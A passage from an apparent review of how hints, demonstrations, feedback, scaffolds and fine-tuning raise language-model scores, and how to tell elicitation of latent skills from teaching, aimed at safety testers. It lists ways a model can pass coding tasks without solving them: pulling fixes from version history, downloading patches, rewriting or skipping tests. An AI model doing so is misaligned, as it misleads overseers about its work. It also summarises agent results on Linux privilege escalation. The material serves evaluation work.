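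The timing of hints affects how much a tester can learn from them. *HintMR* (2026) gives small models the full sequence of hints for a mathematics problem at once. In one example, a model with 7 billion weights reached the right answer with seven hints. Without hints, the model's individual steps were correct, but it ignored a constraint needed to identify the solution. A hint can state such a constraint, but when a model receives all the hints together, its success does not show which of them mattered.

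*FlashAdventure* (2025), a test built on adventure games, gives each hint only after the model has gone a set number of steps without progress. In one game, a model received guidance on the relevant patterns and still failed to reach the first milestone. When a model fails after being told what to do, it probably has trouble carrying out the step, for example in reading the screen correctly.

A list of subtasks is also a hint. Cybench, a set of security challenges, has an optional mode that guides the model through each challenge with subtasks, and *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) points out that this guidance changes the performance being measured. A question such as "Which file contains the password?" reveals that there is a password and that it is in a file. Starting the model from a completed milestone would give it even more information. Fixed steps can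 also lower a score unfairly, because a checker written to look for the older command *cme* may not recognise the newer *nxc*.

### Demonstrations and the three zones

A gain from demonstrations may mean that the examples made clear what kind of answer the tester wanted, or that the model picked up a rule from them. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, used demonstrations to apply Vygotsky's idea to individual problems. For each problem $x$, they compared the model's output without demonstrations, $y^{\varnothing}$, and with a set of demonstrations $c$, $y^{c}$. A function $\mathcal{F}$ scores the output, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score. This gives three zones:

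| Zone | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | $\mathcal{F}(y^{\varnothing}) > \tau$ | not needed |
| Solved only with demonstrations | $\mathcal{F}(y^{\varnothing}) < \tau$ | $\mathcal{F}(y^{c}) > \tau$ |
| Unsolved | $\mathcal{F}(y^{\varnothing}) < \tau$ | $\mathcal{F}(y^{c}) < \tau$ |

Cui and Sachan tested eight of Meta's open Llama models. They used the 7B and 13B sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B and 70B sizes of Llama 3 (B stands for billions of weights), each with and without training to follow instructions. The models had to answer 1,319 primary-school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset and classify 6,703 texts from EZStance as in favour of, against or neutral towards something.

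They chose the demonstrations for each problem separately, using its known answer. Two search methods first collected examples that resembled the problem and its answer together, or the answer alone. Cui and Sachan also added random examples from the less similar half of the results, in case a dissimilar one turned out to be useful. They then built a set of eight, one at a time. At each step they added the candidate that made the known answer $y$ most probable:

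$$c_i = \arg\max_{c}\; P(y \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{i-1}, c, x).$$

Choosing demonstrations this way requires knowing the answer, so nobody could do it in ordinary use. This is mostly an advantage when testing what a model cannot do, because a failure despite unusually favourable help is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability.

With these demonstrations, the instruction-trained 8B model did about as well on GSM8K as the two 70B models. Cui and Sachan measured the share of problems that models solved either alone or with the chosen demonstrations, and compared it with the results of KATE, a standard method that selects examples by similarity without using the answer. KATE's results were about 20% lower on average. Its demonstrations also made models fail some problems they had solved alone, which lowered accuracy by up to 14% on GSM8K and 18% on EZStance. For Llama-3-70B, these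 losses outweighed the gains.

The three zones don't show such reversals, because any task that the model solves alone stays in the first zone even if the model later fails it. In the 200-task example, the zones would contain 80, 36 and 84 tasks, with the 12 new failures counted among the 80.

The zones also differed between models. For each pair of models, Cui and Sachan calculated the share of problems in the smaller zone that were also in the larger one. On GSM8K, this share averaged 84% for problems the models solved alone but only 42% for unsolved problems. Whether a problem went unsolved therefore depended partly on the model, not only on the problem's difficulty.

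#### Predicting who gains from demonstrations

To predict the zones for new problems, Cui and Sachan fitted a response model with a separate term for learnability:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\theta^{\top}\alpha - d + g\,\theta_c^{\top}\alpha_c\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of numbers describing the language model's skills, $\alpha$ describes which skills the problem calls for, and $d$ is the problem's difficulty. The switch $g$ is 0 without demonstrations and 1 with them. The last term, $\theta_c^{\top}\alpha_c$, is the learnability, or how much this language model gains from demonstrations on this problem. If $\theta^{\top}\alpha - d$ is −1, the chance of success without demonstrations is 27%. With demonstrations, a learnability of 2 raises it to 73%, and a learnability of 0.5 raises it only to 38%. Learnability depends on both the language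 model and the problem, whereas in the model that Dörfler and colleagues describe for children, learning ability depends only on the child.

The response model estimates a problem's traits from its text, so it can make predictions without any demonstrations as input. Given one problem that a language model solved with demonstrations and one that it failed, the response model ranked the solved one higher about 82% of the time on GSM8K and 66% on EZStance, compared with 50% by chance. Cui and Sachan suspect that on some tasks the result depends more on which demonstrations the language model receives.

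How close a model was to solving a problem alone did not reliably predict the problem's learnability. On GSM8K, the two had a weak to moderate positive correlation, between 0.07 and 0.53 depending on the model. On EZStance, the correlation was negative, so harder items tended to benefit more.

#### Agreement with fine-tuning

Cui and Sachan also found that problems that were easier to learn from demonstrations were easier to learn through fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K for five passes through the data and recorded the training loss on each problem, which is high when the model assigns the reference solution a low probability. Loss was highest for problems the model had not solved even with demonstrations, lower for those it had solved only with demonstrations, and lowest for those it had solved without them. In a related experiment, training that started with the problems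 predicted to gain most from demonstrations usually worked better than training in random order.

If this agreement were general, a tester could use demonstrations to predict the results of fine-tuning, which takes more compute. The evidence for that is weak, because the loss comparison covers one model on one dataset and includes only problems the model was training on. A high loss also means only that training was slow to fit a problem, not that it failed. Some agreement was to be expected anyway, because the loss and the choice of demonstrations both depend on the probability the model assigns to the known answer.

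#### Why "unsolved" overestimates what is out of reach

Cui and Sachan state that their unsolved zone includes some problems that demonstrations could help with. There are about $10^{24}$ ordered ways to choose eight examples from a pool of 1,000, and their search tries only a tiny fraction of them. It can also miss two examples that work only as a pair, because neither looks useful alone. Their prompts had almost no instructions, and the models had no tools. A better search could remove problems from the zone but not add any, because problems already solved with demonstrations would still count as solved. The share of problems outside the zone is therefore a lower estimate of what the best demonstrations could achieve, but a safety tester who wants a ceiling on performance needs an upper estimate.

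The boundary of the middle zone has a different weakness. EZStance has only three possible answers. If the right answer is "favor", the search might select eight texts all labelled "favor", and the model might repeat the label without understanding the ninth text. The item would then count as solved with demonstrations. This is less likely with GSM8K, because its answers are worked solutions, and repeating one from another problem will rarely give the right number.

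### Feedback on earlier answers

Feedback responds to what the model has just done, which makes it more useful than a prepared hint but also easier to overdo. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model as an interviewer on 55 programming tasks. The interviewer has the reference solution and comments on each attempt. The tested model revises its program until the interviewer accepts it or the rounds run out.

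The interviewer is supposed to give minimal hints, but in one published example it told OpenAI's o3-mini which function to call. It also gave the exact names of the dataset and configuration to load, "as shown in the reference solution", so the model had little to do but copy them. Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that ordinary one-attempt benchmarks severely underestimate language models, but with feedback like this, part of the improvement comes from the interviewer.

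Their scoring can also turn a small correction into a large gain. A requirement earns credit only if the model has also met the requirements it depends on. Suppose a program has to load some data and then do three things with it, and only the loading is wrong. It scores 0 out of 4. If one hint leads the model to fix the loading, the score rises to 4 out of 4, although the other three parts were already right.

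A tester can help a model without revealing the current answer by giving feedback only on earlier problems. *EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges 648 problems into 182 sequences of seven, with most problems appearing in about two sequences. Each sequence covers one type of task. In one, every problem is a sliding-tile puzzle with a different grid or starting position. Before each new problem, the model sees the earlier problems, its own answers and GPT-4o's comments on those answers. GPT-4o marks each answer against criteria written by people, and human checkers agreed with its marks more than 95% of the time. The table gives each model's accuracy, first on separate problems and then in sequence with feedback.

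| Model | Separate problems (%) | In sequence with feedback (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1 | 51.6 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7 | 46.4 | −9.3 |
| o3-mini | 54.3 | 64.8 | +10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5 | 41.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 32.7 | +0.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3 | 31.2 | −0.1 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet-Thinking | 31.2 | 37.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 28.4 | 35.6 | +7.2 |
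| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 23.8 | 25.5 | +1.7 |

The two models with the best unassisted scores both did worse with feedback, and o3-mini overtook them. Dou and colleagues conclude that learning ability is not strongly related to unassisted performance. Learning ability also varied by task. GPT-4o gained 18 points in mathematical reasoning but almost nothing in sequential reasoning, and seven of the nine models got worse at summarising. For most models, feedback on their own answers to earlier problems worked better than example answers to the same problems.

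These models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is out of date. The falls are also hard to interpret. By the seventh problem, the prompt contains six earlier problems with answers and comments, and a model may do worse simply because the prompt is long. Putting six unrelated problems before the seventh would help to show whether length is the cause. The gains probably understate learning, because the average includes the first problem in each sequence, when the model has not yet had any feedback.

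### Tools and scaffolds

If a scaffold raises the score, then a task that the software took over, such as keeping notes, was probably limiting the model, rather than the reasoning in between. The ARC-AGI-3 results are an example.

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) compared how much guidance and scaffolding help language models gain administrator rights on a Linux computer. The scaffold added features such as retrieval of reference text and an analysis step. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, succeeded in 8% of cases without help and 8% with guidance alone. The scaffold alone helped small models only slightly. With both, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded in 67% of cases, the same as the much stronger GPT-4o with guidance, and Llama3.1 70B rose from 17% to 83%.

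The percentages are consistent with a set of only about a dozen cases, each worth about eight points, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, the jump for Qwen2.5 7B is far larger than the sum of the separate gains. A tester who tries each form of help separately could therefore conclude that a model can improve only a little more, when combining them would multiply its score.

Tools also let a model fetch the answer. Cai and colleagues encountered this when they built coding tasks from changes that programmers had already made to real projects, so a correct solution existed somewhere. They list ways a model can pass such a task without solving it. The model can recover the solution from the project's version history, download the corrected code, install a version that already includes the fix, or find a solved copy elsewhere on the disk. It can also rewrite the tests or skip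 the ones that fail.

Internet access can raise a score either by letting a model read the documentation and then write the repair itself, or by letting it download a finished repair. A malicious user has the internet too, but if she wants something that nobody has made before, she will have no finished copy to download. To prevent or detect copying, testers can remove the project's history, block the network and read the record of what the model did.

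### Fine-tuning and learning aptitude

Fine-tuning can supply the most of all. Cai and colleagues measure how efficiently a model responds to it, which they call learning aptitude. They fine-tune several models on the same examples from one field, test saved copies as training proceeds and fit a line to the scores:

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}.$$

$N$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, counted in training steps, and $N_0$ is the amount at the first saved copy. The fitted score for that copy is $b$, and the slope $k$ is the number of points gained for every tenfold increase in data. A model with a slope of 9 gains nine points between 100 and 1,000 steps, and another nine between 1,000 and 10,000. Reaching a target score $s^*$ therefore takes $N_0 \cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$ steps.

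Cai and colleagues compared their model with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model of the same size. They tested both models on using software functions (BFCL) and repairing real software projects (SWE-bench Pro).

| Test | Model | First score | Final score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (steps 55 to 3,485) | 801-30B-A3B | 31.32 | 48.65 | 8.62 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.04 | 46.26 | 3.33 |
| SWE-bench Pro (steps 30 to 1,922) | 801-30B-A3B | 26.95 | 43.37 | 9.15 |
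| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 | 8.76 | 5.03 |

On BFCL, 801-30B-A3B started almost nine points behind its rival and finished ahead, so anyone who compared the two after a little fine-tuning would have chosen the wrong model for extensive fine-tuning. The result comes from 801-30B-A3B's developers and covers only two tests and one rival.

A straight line also describes these scores only roughly. On BFCL, lines drawn from the two models' first scores with the fitted slopes would cross at about step 2,450, but 801-30B-A3B was ahead from step 697 onwards. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored zero up to step 120, which flattens its fitted slope to 5.03 points per tenfold increase. From step 120 to the end, it gained about 7.3. A model that scores zero after a little fine-tuning may therefore be about to improve faster than its slope implies. The line also never levels off, so it can't show where improvement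 would stop.

Fine-tuning revealed progress that direct testing missed. During one stretch of 801-30B-A3B's original training, its direct score on one group of benchmarks stayed near 61. Cai and colleagues gave copies saved during that stretch the same short course of fine-tuning and tested them on another group of benchmarks, where scores rose from 65.34 to 66.83 for later copies. The rise was small, and the researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning to see how much scores vary by chance. In a later stretch, the score after fine-tuning rose more clearly, from 70.54 to 72.93, while the direct score again hardly changed.

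Training data that overlap with the test can reveal its answers. Cui and Sachan worried that the Llama models might already have been trained on GSM8K's training problems, so they used 1,000 of its test problems for fine-tuning and kept the other 319 for evaluation. Cai and colleagues screened their main training text against SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, by looking for shared runs of eight words or word-pieces. This method finds copied questions but can miss reworded ones. It would also miss a problem that differs from a training example only in its names and numbers, which a model could solve by following the example step by step.

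## Did the help reveal a capability or teach one?

Suppose two models each score 20% on a chemistry test, and each scores 70% after a tester fine-tunes it. The first model learned plenty of chemistry in its original training, and fine-tuning only taught it what kind of answer the tester wanted. The second knew almost no chemistry and learned it from the fine-tuning examples. Someone else could probably get 70% from the first model with a handful of examples or a lucky prompt, but would have to gather material that teaches the chemistry to get the same score from the second.

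*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case elicitation and the second teaching. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may bring out a latent skill, but face a higher and more predictable barrier when the skill has to be taught. Accuracy can't separate the two cases, since both models start at 20% and end at 70%. The number of examples isn't a safe guide either, as with the ten-word code book. They instead measure how much useful information the model takes from the training data.

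### Excess description length

Their measure starts from the loss on a label, which is the answer part of a training example. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss falls as the probability rises, from 3 bits at one in eight to 1 bit at a half and 0.5 bits at about 71%.

The same number is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who has the same model. Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has a set of questions with their labels, while Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice sends the first label in a code that uses shorter messages for labels to which the model assigns higher probability. Both then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and Alice uses the updated model to send the second label. By the end, Bob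 has all the labels and can train his copy into the same final model as Alice's. The total length of her message is the sum of the losses on each label, measured just before the model was trained on that label.

Some of that message is of no lasting use, because even the trained model can't predict new labels perfectly. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model. The remainder is the excess description length (EDL):

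$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th question and label, $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before it trains on them, and $\ell$ is the loss. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average loss of the final model, $\theta^*$, on questions it has not seen. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum covers only the first pass, but $\theta^*$ is the model after the last pass.

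Random labels are a useful check on the formula. With four equally likely labels and no pattern to find, each label takes 2 bits to encode at the start of training and a new one still takes 2 bits at the end, so the EDL is zero. The model may have memorised every training label, but it has learned nothing that helps with other questions.

#### Two invented cases

Two models start with a loss of 3 bits per label and finish with a loss of 0.5 bits on new questions. The first trains on four labels, with losses of 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits in turn, so Alice's message is 5 bits long. Four new labels would take 2 bits, which leaves an EDL of 3 bits. The second model trains on a hundred labels, and its loss falls evenly from 3 bits to 0.5. Its average loss is about 1.75 bits, so the message is about 175 bits long. A hundred new labels would take 50 bits, which leaves an EDL of about 125 bits. Both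 models improved by 2.5 bits per label, but the second absorbed about forty times as much information.

It helps to see what the measure would give for each model at both amounts of data.

| Labels | First model: total EDL (bits) | Per label | Second model: total EDL (bits) | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | about 125 | about 1.25 |

After four labels, the second model has a lower EDL than the first only because it has barely begun to learn, with its loss still at about 2.9 bits. A small EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if performance has improved a lot, and comparing models' EDLs makes sense only when their final performance is similar.

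The per-label figures move in opposite directions. The first model learned what it needed almost at once, so further labels are redundant and its average falls. The second model's average rises while it is learning and would fall only after it had finished. Donoway and colleagues expect that, in general, EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows if training elicits a capability, but may rise first if it teaches one. A tester can therefore train on several dataset sizes and look at the shape of the curve instead of relying on one number.

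### One decisive example

In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a single example can greatly improve the learner's performance because the learner already knows several possible rules and is unsure only which one applies. Suppose there are eight equally likely rules and each gives a different answer to the first question. The label for that question provides 3 bits of information and rules out all but one rule. From then on, the learner can answer every question of that kind. Those 3 bits are needed only once, and they may reduce the information needed for each later answer by up to 3 bits.

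A pretrained model may be able to solve the problems in an unfamiliar test but unable to tell what kind of reply the tester wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could reply "4", describe the question as an addition problem or write "2 × 2". One example shows the model which kind of reply to give, but the model could already do the arithmetic.

Even a yes-or-no label can carry more than one bit if it is surprising. If seven of the eight rules predict "no" and one predicts "yes", a "yes" carries 3 bits and leaves one rule, while a "no" carries only about 0.2 bits and leaves seven. Donoway and colleagues put the limit for such a label at one bit, which is correct for the average label when the learner's expectations are well calibrated, but not for every label.

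### Learning the format

Answer format can make the measure misleading because models usually learn it quickly. Suppose a test wants answers of the form "The answer is 12". Encoding the wording takes 4 bits on the first example, then 2, 1 and 0.5 on the next three, and none after that. Encoding the number takes 3 bits every time, because the model isn't getting better at the sums. After ten examples the EDL is 7.5 bits, or 0.75 per example, and after fifty it is 0.15 per example. This fall in EDL per example looks like elicitation, but the model has learned only how to phrase its answers.

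If the model starts to learn the sums later, its curve will fall and then rise. A tester who stops too early would see only the fall. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer, or teaching the format before the measurement starts.

### Learning many separate facts

Some tasks consist of many pieces that a model has to meet one by one. A model that is learning the capitals of 100 countries gets no help with Peru from an example about Kenya. Donoway and colleagues treat this as a coupon collector's problem, after the puzzle of how many packets a person must buy to collect every card in a set. With $K$ equally common facts, each of which saves $\Delta$ bits once the model knows it, the expected EDL per example after $n$ examples is

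$$\frac{\mathrm{EDL}}{n}\approx\Delta\cdot\frac{1-e^{-r}-r\,e^{-r}}{r},\qquad r=\frac{n}{K}.$$

Here $r$ is the average number of examples per fact. For 100 facts worth 1 bit each, the formula gives about 0.05 bits per example after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. The peak comes at 179 examples, which cover about 83 of the facts. Before the peak, each new example is likely to contain something new, and the final model can apply more of what it has learned to the test. After the peak, most examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

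In real skills, some facts are more common than others, and learning one often helps with another. Rare material also has little effect on an average. If training saves 3 bits per question on 1% of a test and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.03 bits. That 1% could be the dangerous part of a broad chemistry test, so a safety tester would need to measure it separately.

### The training method changes the answer

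EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the task. One part of that algorithm is the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. Suppose a tester trains the first model from the invented cases with too low a learning rate, and its loss falls evenly from 3 bits to 0.5 over forty labels instead of dropping after one. The message is then about 70 bits long, and forty new labels would take 20, so the EDL is about 50 bits instead of 3, even though the model and its prior knowledge are the same.

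Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence on the training method as a feature, because some methods extract information more efficiently than others. They advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models. The dependence is more awkward for a safety tester, because clumsy training can make a latent skill look as if the model had to learn it from scratch. The tester would then overestimate how much information other people need. Reaching good performance with very little information is strong evidence that the skill was nearly there, but needing a lot is much weaker evidence that it was absent, because somebody else may have a better method.

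The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, where each training question comes with a label. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work. They also stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, not understanding. The EDL could be the same whether a model improved by learning a real method or by picking up a regularity in the wording of the questions.

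### Teaching the skill beforehand

Researchers risk arguing in a circle if they decide that a skill was latent because the model needed little information, and then present the small amount of information as a discovery about latent skills. They need an independent way of knowing which models already had the skill.

Researchers can ensure that a model already has a skill by teaching it beforehand. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment from a companion study in which the researchers taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, before measuring EDL on a target task. This prior teaching cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It also changed the pattern of EDL from the one expected for teaching to the one expected for elicitation. Because the researchers chose which models had the prior skill, the experiment supports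 the claim that existing knowledge caused the drop in information needed.

*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex reasoning. Donoway and colleagues also describe a control in which randomly shuffling the labels reduced the EDL almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

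The causal test is the most convincing part, but it covers a fairly simple case, since a model that has already learned multiplication has most of what it needs for a related multiplication task. Many dangerous tasks would probably be less clear-cut. If a model knew the textbook chemistry but lacked the practical steps, for example, the same fine-tuning might reveal one part of the skill and teach another.

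Many people fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when they had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of information per trainable weight in elicitation, and more than 1 bit per weight in teaching. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. The teaching threshold is close enough to this figure to suggest that the adapter was running out of capacity. That can't explain the elicitation threshold, which is far lower, and Donoway and colleagues leave the reason open.

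### Training a handful of weights

Training fewer weights also limits how much fine-tuning can teach. The weights of a 7-billion-weight model take up gigabytes, which is plenty of room for a new skill. A hundred 16-bit numbers take up 200 bytes, less than a short paragraph of text. If training only those hundred numbers makes a model much better at a complicated task, most of the skill must have come from somewhere else.

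*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tried this with randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If a model scored 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 60%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95% of the gap. The share recovered fitted a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off as the number of trained weights increased. These weight counts are upper limits on how many a model needs, because choosing the weights more carefully might recover as much with fewer.

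The result is good evidence that fine-tuning often draws on existing knowledge, but the gap may have several causes. If half of it comes from answering in the wrong format, changing a few dozen weights could recover that half without improving the model on the harder part of the task. The result is also reported as "up to", so it describes the best cases.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, that adjusted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fixed random matrices. This raised the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training just one raised it about four points above the original 76%.

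In another experiment in the same paper, Morris and colleagues took their baseline from earlier work, where the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, rather than 76%. Training 13 numbers raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of less than four points instead of fifteen. Since the model was the same, the difference in starting scores presumably comes from test conditions such as the prompt or the required answer format. Much of the fifteen-point gain may therefore come from the model adjusting to those conditions.

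Harder problems give better evidence. In that second experiment, training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 30.0% to 54.5%, compared with 62.5% after full fine-tuning. 26 bytes seems too little to contain that much mathematics. However, the model's original training data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for the Qwen models, which needed fewer trained weights than Llama models at every scale.

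The training method also mattered. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions instead of rewards, the model reached only 83% on GSM8K. They estimate that training on solutions needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They explain this by saying that worked solutions include many details irrelevant to getting the right answer, and training on them doesn't separate those details from the ones that matter. A reward carries much less information, but that information is about whether the answer is right. A tester who used only worked solutions might have concluded that the model needed a lot of teaching. Whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version could do at all is a separate dispute.

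The number of weights needed also depends on the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) compared two image-recognition tasks, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). CIFAR-100 needed more trainable dimensions, although the networks were almost the same size. So if a model needs many trained weights, it may lack the skill, or the task may be harder. The paper also tried the method on one very small pretrained language model and cautions against extending the result to large ones.

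A tiny update can take a lot of computation to find. For the GSM8K result, Morris and colleagues made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, about 90,000 attempts in all. The 26 bytes measure how much the training changed the model, not how much computation the search took. But once someone has found those bytes, they fit in a text message, and anyone with the model's weights and the code that applies the update can use them.

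### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

Researchers can also restrict the number of examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 reasoning traces, which are long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse.

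The researchers suggest that general reasoning may already be partly latent in the larger model. But fine-tuning a larger model also changes more weights, which leaves more room to learn something new. To address this, they trained the 32B model through an adapter with only 0.03% as many weights, and it still improved substantially.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained an adapter of this kind on 1,000 traces and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

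| Test | Original model (%) | Small adapter (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The AIME scores match 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so a couple of problems either way would change the first percentage considerably. And 0.03% of 32 billion weights is still nearly 10 million. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight, such an adapter could store more than two megabytes, enough for a few novels. That is far more than 26 bytes, so these results do much less to rule out teaching.

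Twenty-nine examples is also more data than it sounds. The 1,000 traces used by Ward and colleagues came to roughly 10 million tokens. If the 29 traces were of similar length, they contained about 290,000 tokens, which is more text than most textbooks contain. By contrast, each multiple-choice example supplied only about one token of information in trials with deliberately locked skills, according to the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*.

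A larger model may also be a better learner. It could learn a new method from 29 traces when a small model would need thousands, and the adapter experiment doesn't exclude this. One could check by teaching models of all three sizes something none of them could know, such as an invented code. If the largest model learned that much faster as well, its success with 29 traces would be weaker evidence of latent reasoning.

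The small models' failure doesn't show that they couldn't have improved, either. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two small models were trained on growing numbers of reasoning traces for competitive programming, their performance first dropped and then rose steadily. If mathematics follows the same pattern, a small model trained on 29 traces may still be in the initial drop, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that traces don't help it.

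The small models got better at predicting the text of new traces, even though their reasoning scores barely rose or fell. They may have learned the style of a careful solution without the ability to carry one out. EDL counts improved prediction, so it may count such gains even when reasoning has not improved. A related measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) has the same limit. It uses the area of the loss curve above its final level to estimate how much structure a model extracts from data, but the paper notes that this structure need not be relevant to any particular task. A tester therefore needs both the information measure and a score on the task itself.

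### A matter of degree

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put prompts, fine-tuning data and adapters on a single scale. They ask for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance when it has access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

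$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model's weights $\theta$. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or adapter weights it contains. A program that solves school mathematics without a model would presumably be very long, but one that can use a suitable model might be little more than a good prompt.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained usually needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before performance levelled off, but far shorter programs reached the same level after the developers' further training (post-training).

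Nothing on this scale marks the point where revealing ends and teaching begins. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they see no principled way to choose a program length and a score that would count as superficial adaptation, so they report the whole trade-off. This seems right. A few hundred bytes can't contain much chemistry, while a gigabyte can hold an entire small language model. Help of a size between these may supply part of the skill, with the model supplying the rest. Whether the help reveals or teaches can also depend on the target score. A model might reach a moderate score with a short prompt but need a large dataset for the last twenty points. It would then be wrong to call the whole gain "revealed" or "taught".

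The distinction is still useful without an exact boundary, just as "hill" and "mountain" are useful words. If one case needs a thousand times as much information as another, the two are worth telling apart.

A harder problem is that nobody can compute the shortest program. Researchers can only find programs that work, and there might always be a shorter one. So failing to find a short program doesn't show that the model was far from having the skill, and neither does a high EDL or a large number of trained weights or examples.

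### When teaching is cheap too

In the invented cases, teaching took about forty times as much information as elicitation, but it still took only a hundred labels. Collecting the extra labels would take a few minutes if they were on a public website. If each label required a $10,000 laboratory experiment, teaching would cost $1 million and elicitation $40,000. The time and money needed therefore depend on where the information comes from as well as how much of it the model needs.

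Training can also require little computing, whether it reveals reasoning or teaches it. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of up to 1.5 billion weights in mathematical reasoning, on a single graphics processor and in under 24 hours. Success depended heavily on the size of the adapter and on the starting model. Conversely, if only one strange prompt brings out a latent skill, finding that prompt may take longer than fine-tuning on a public dataset.

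For misuse by people, then, whether a capability was elicited or taught matters mainly as a clue to the effort and resources needed to get it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* bounds what a human adversary could get from a model by comparing labour and skills. Someone with the right data, enough computing power and a good training method can get a taught skill as surely as a latent one. Others can therefore judge the effort and resources better if a tester reports the number of examples and tokens, the computing power and the training method she used than if she only calls the capability "elicited" or "taught".

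The distinction matters more if the worry is what a model might do by itself. A model can use a skill it already has without anyone supplying data, and the developer may never discover the skill. If the skill depends on a hundred labels from a laboratory, the model must first get the labels.

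## Practice effects and other misleading gains

A higher score after teaching is little evidence that the teaching helped unless the score would have stayed the same without it. People tend to do better the second time they take a reasoning or memory test, even if nobody has taught them anything or told them which answers were right. Psychologists call this a practice effect or retest effect.

### Second sittings without teaching

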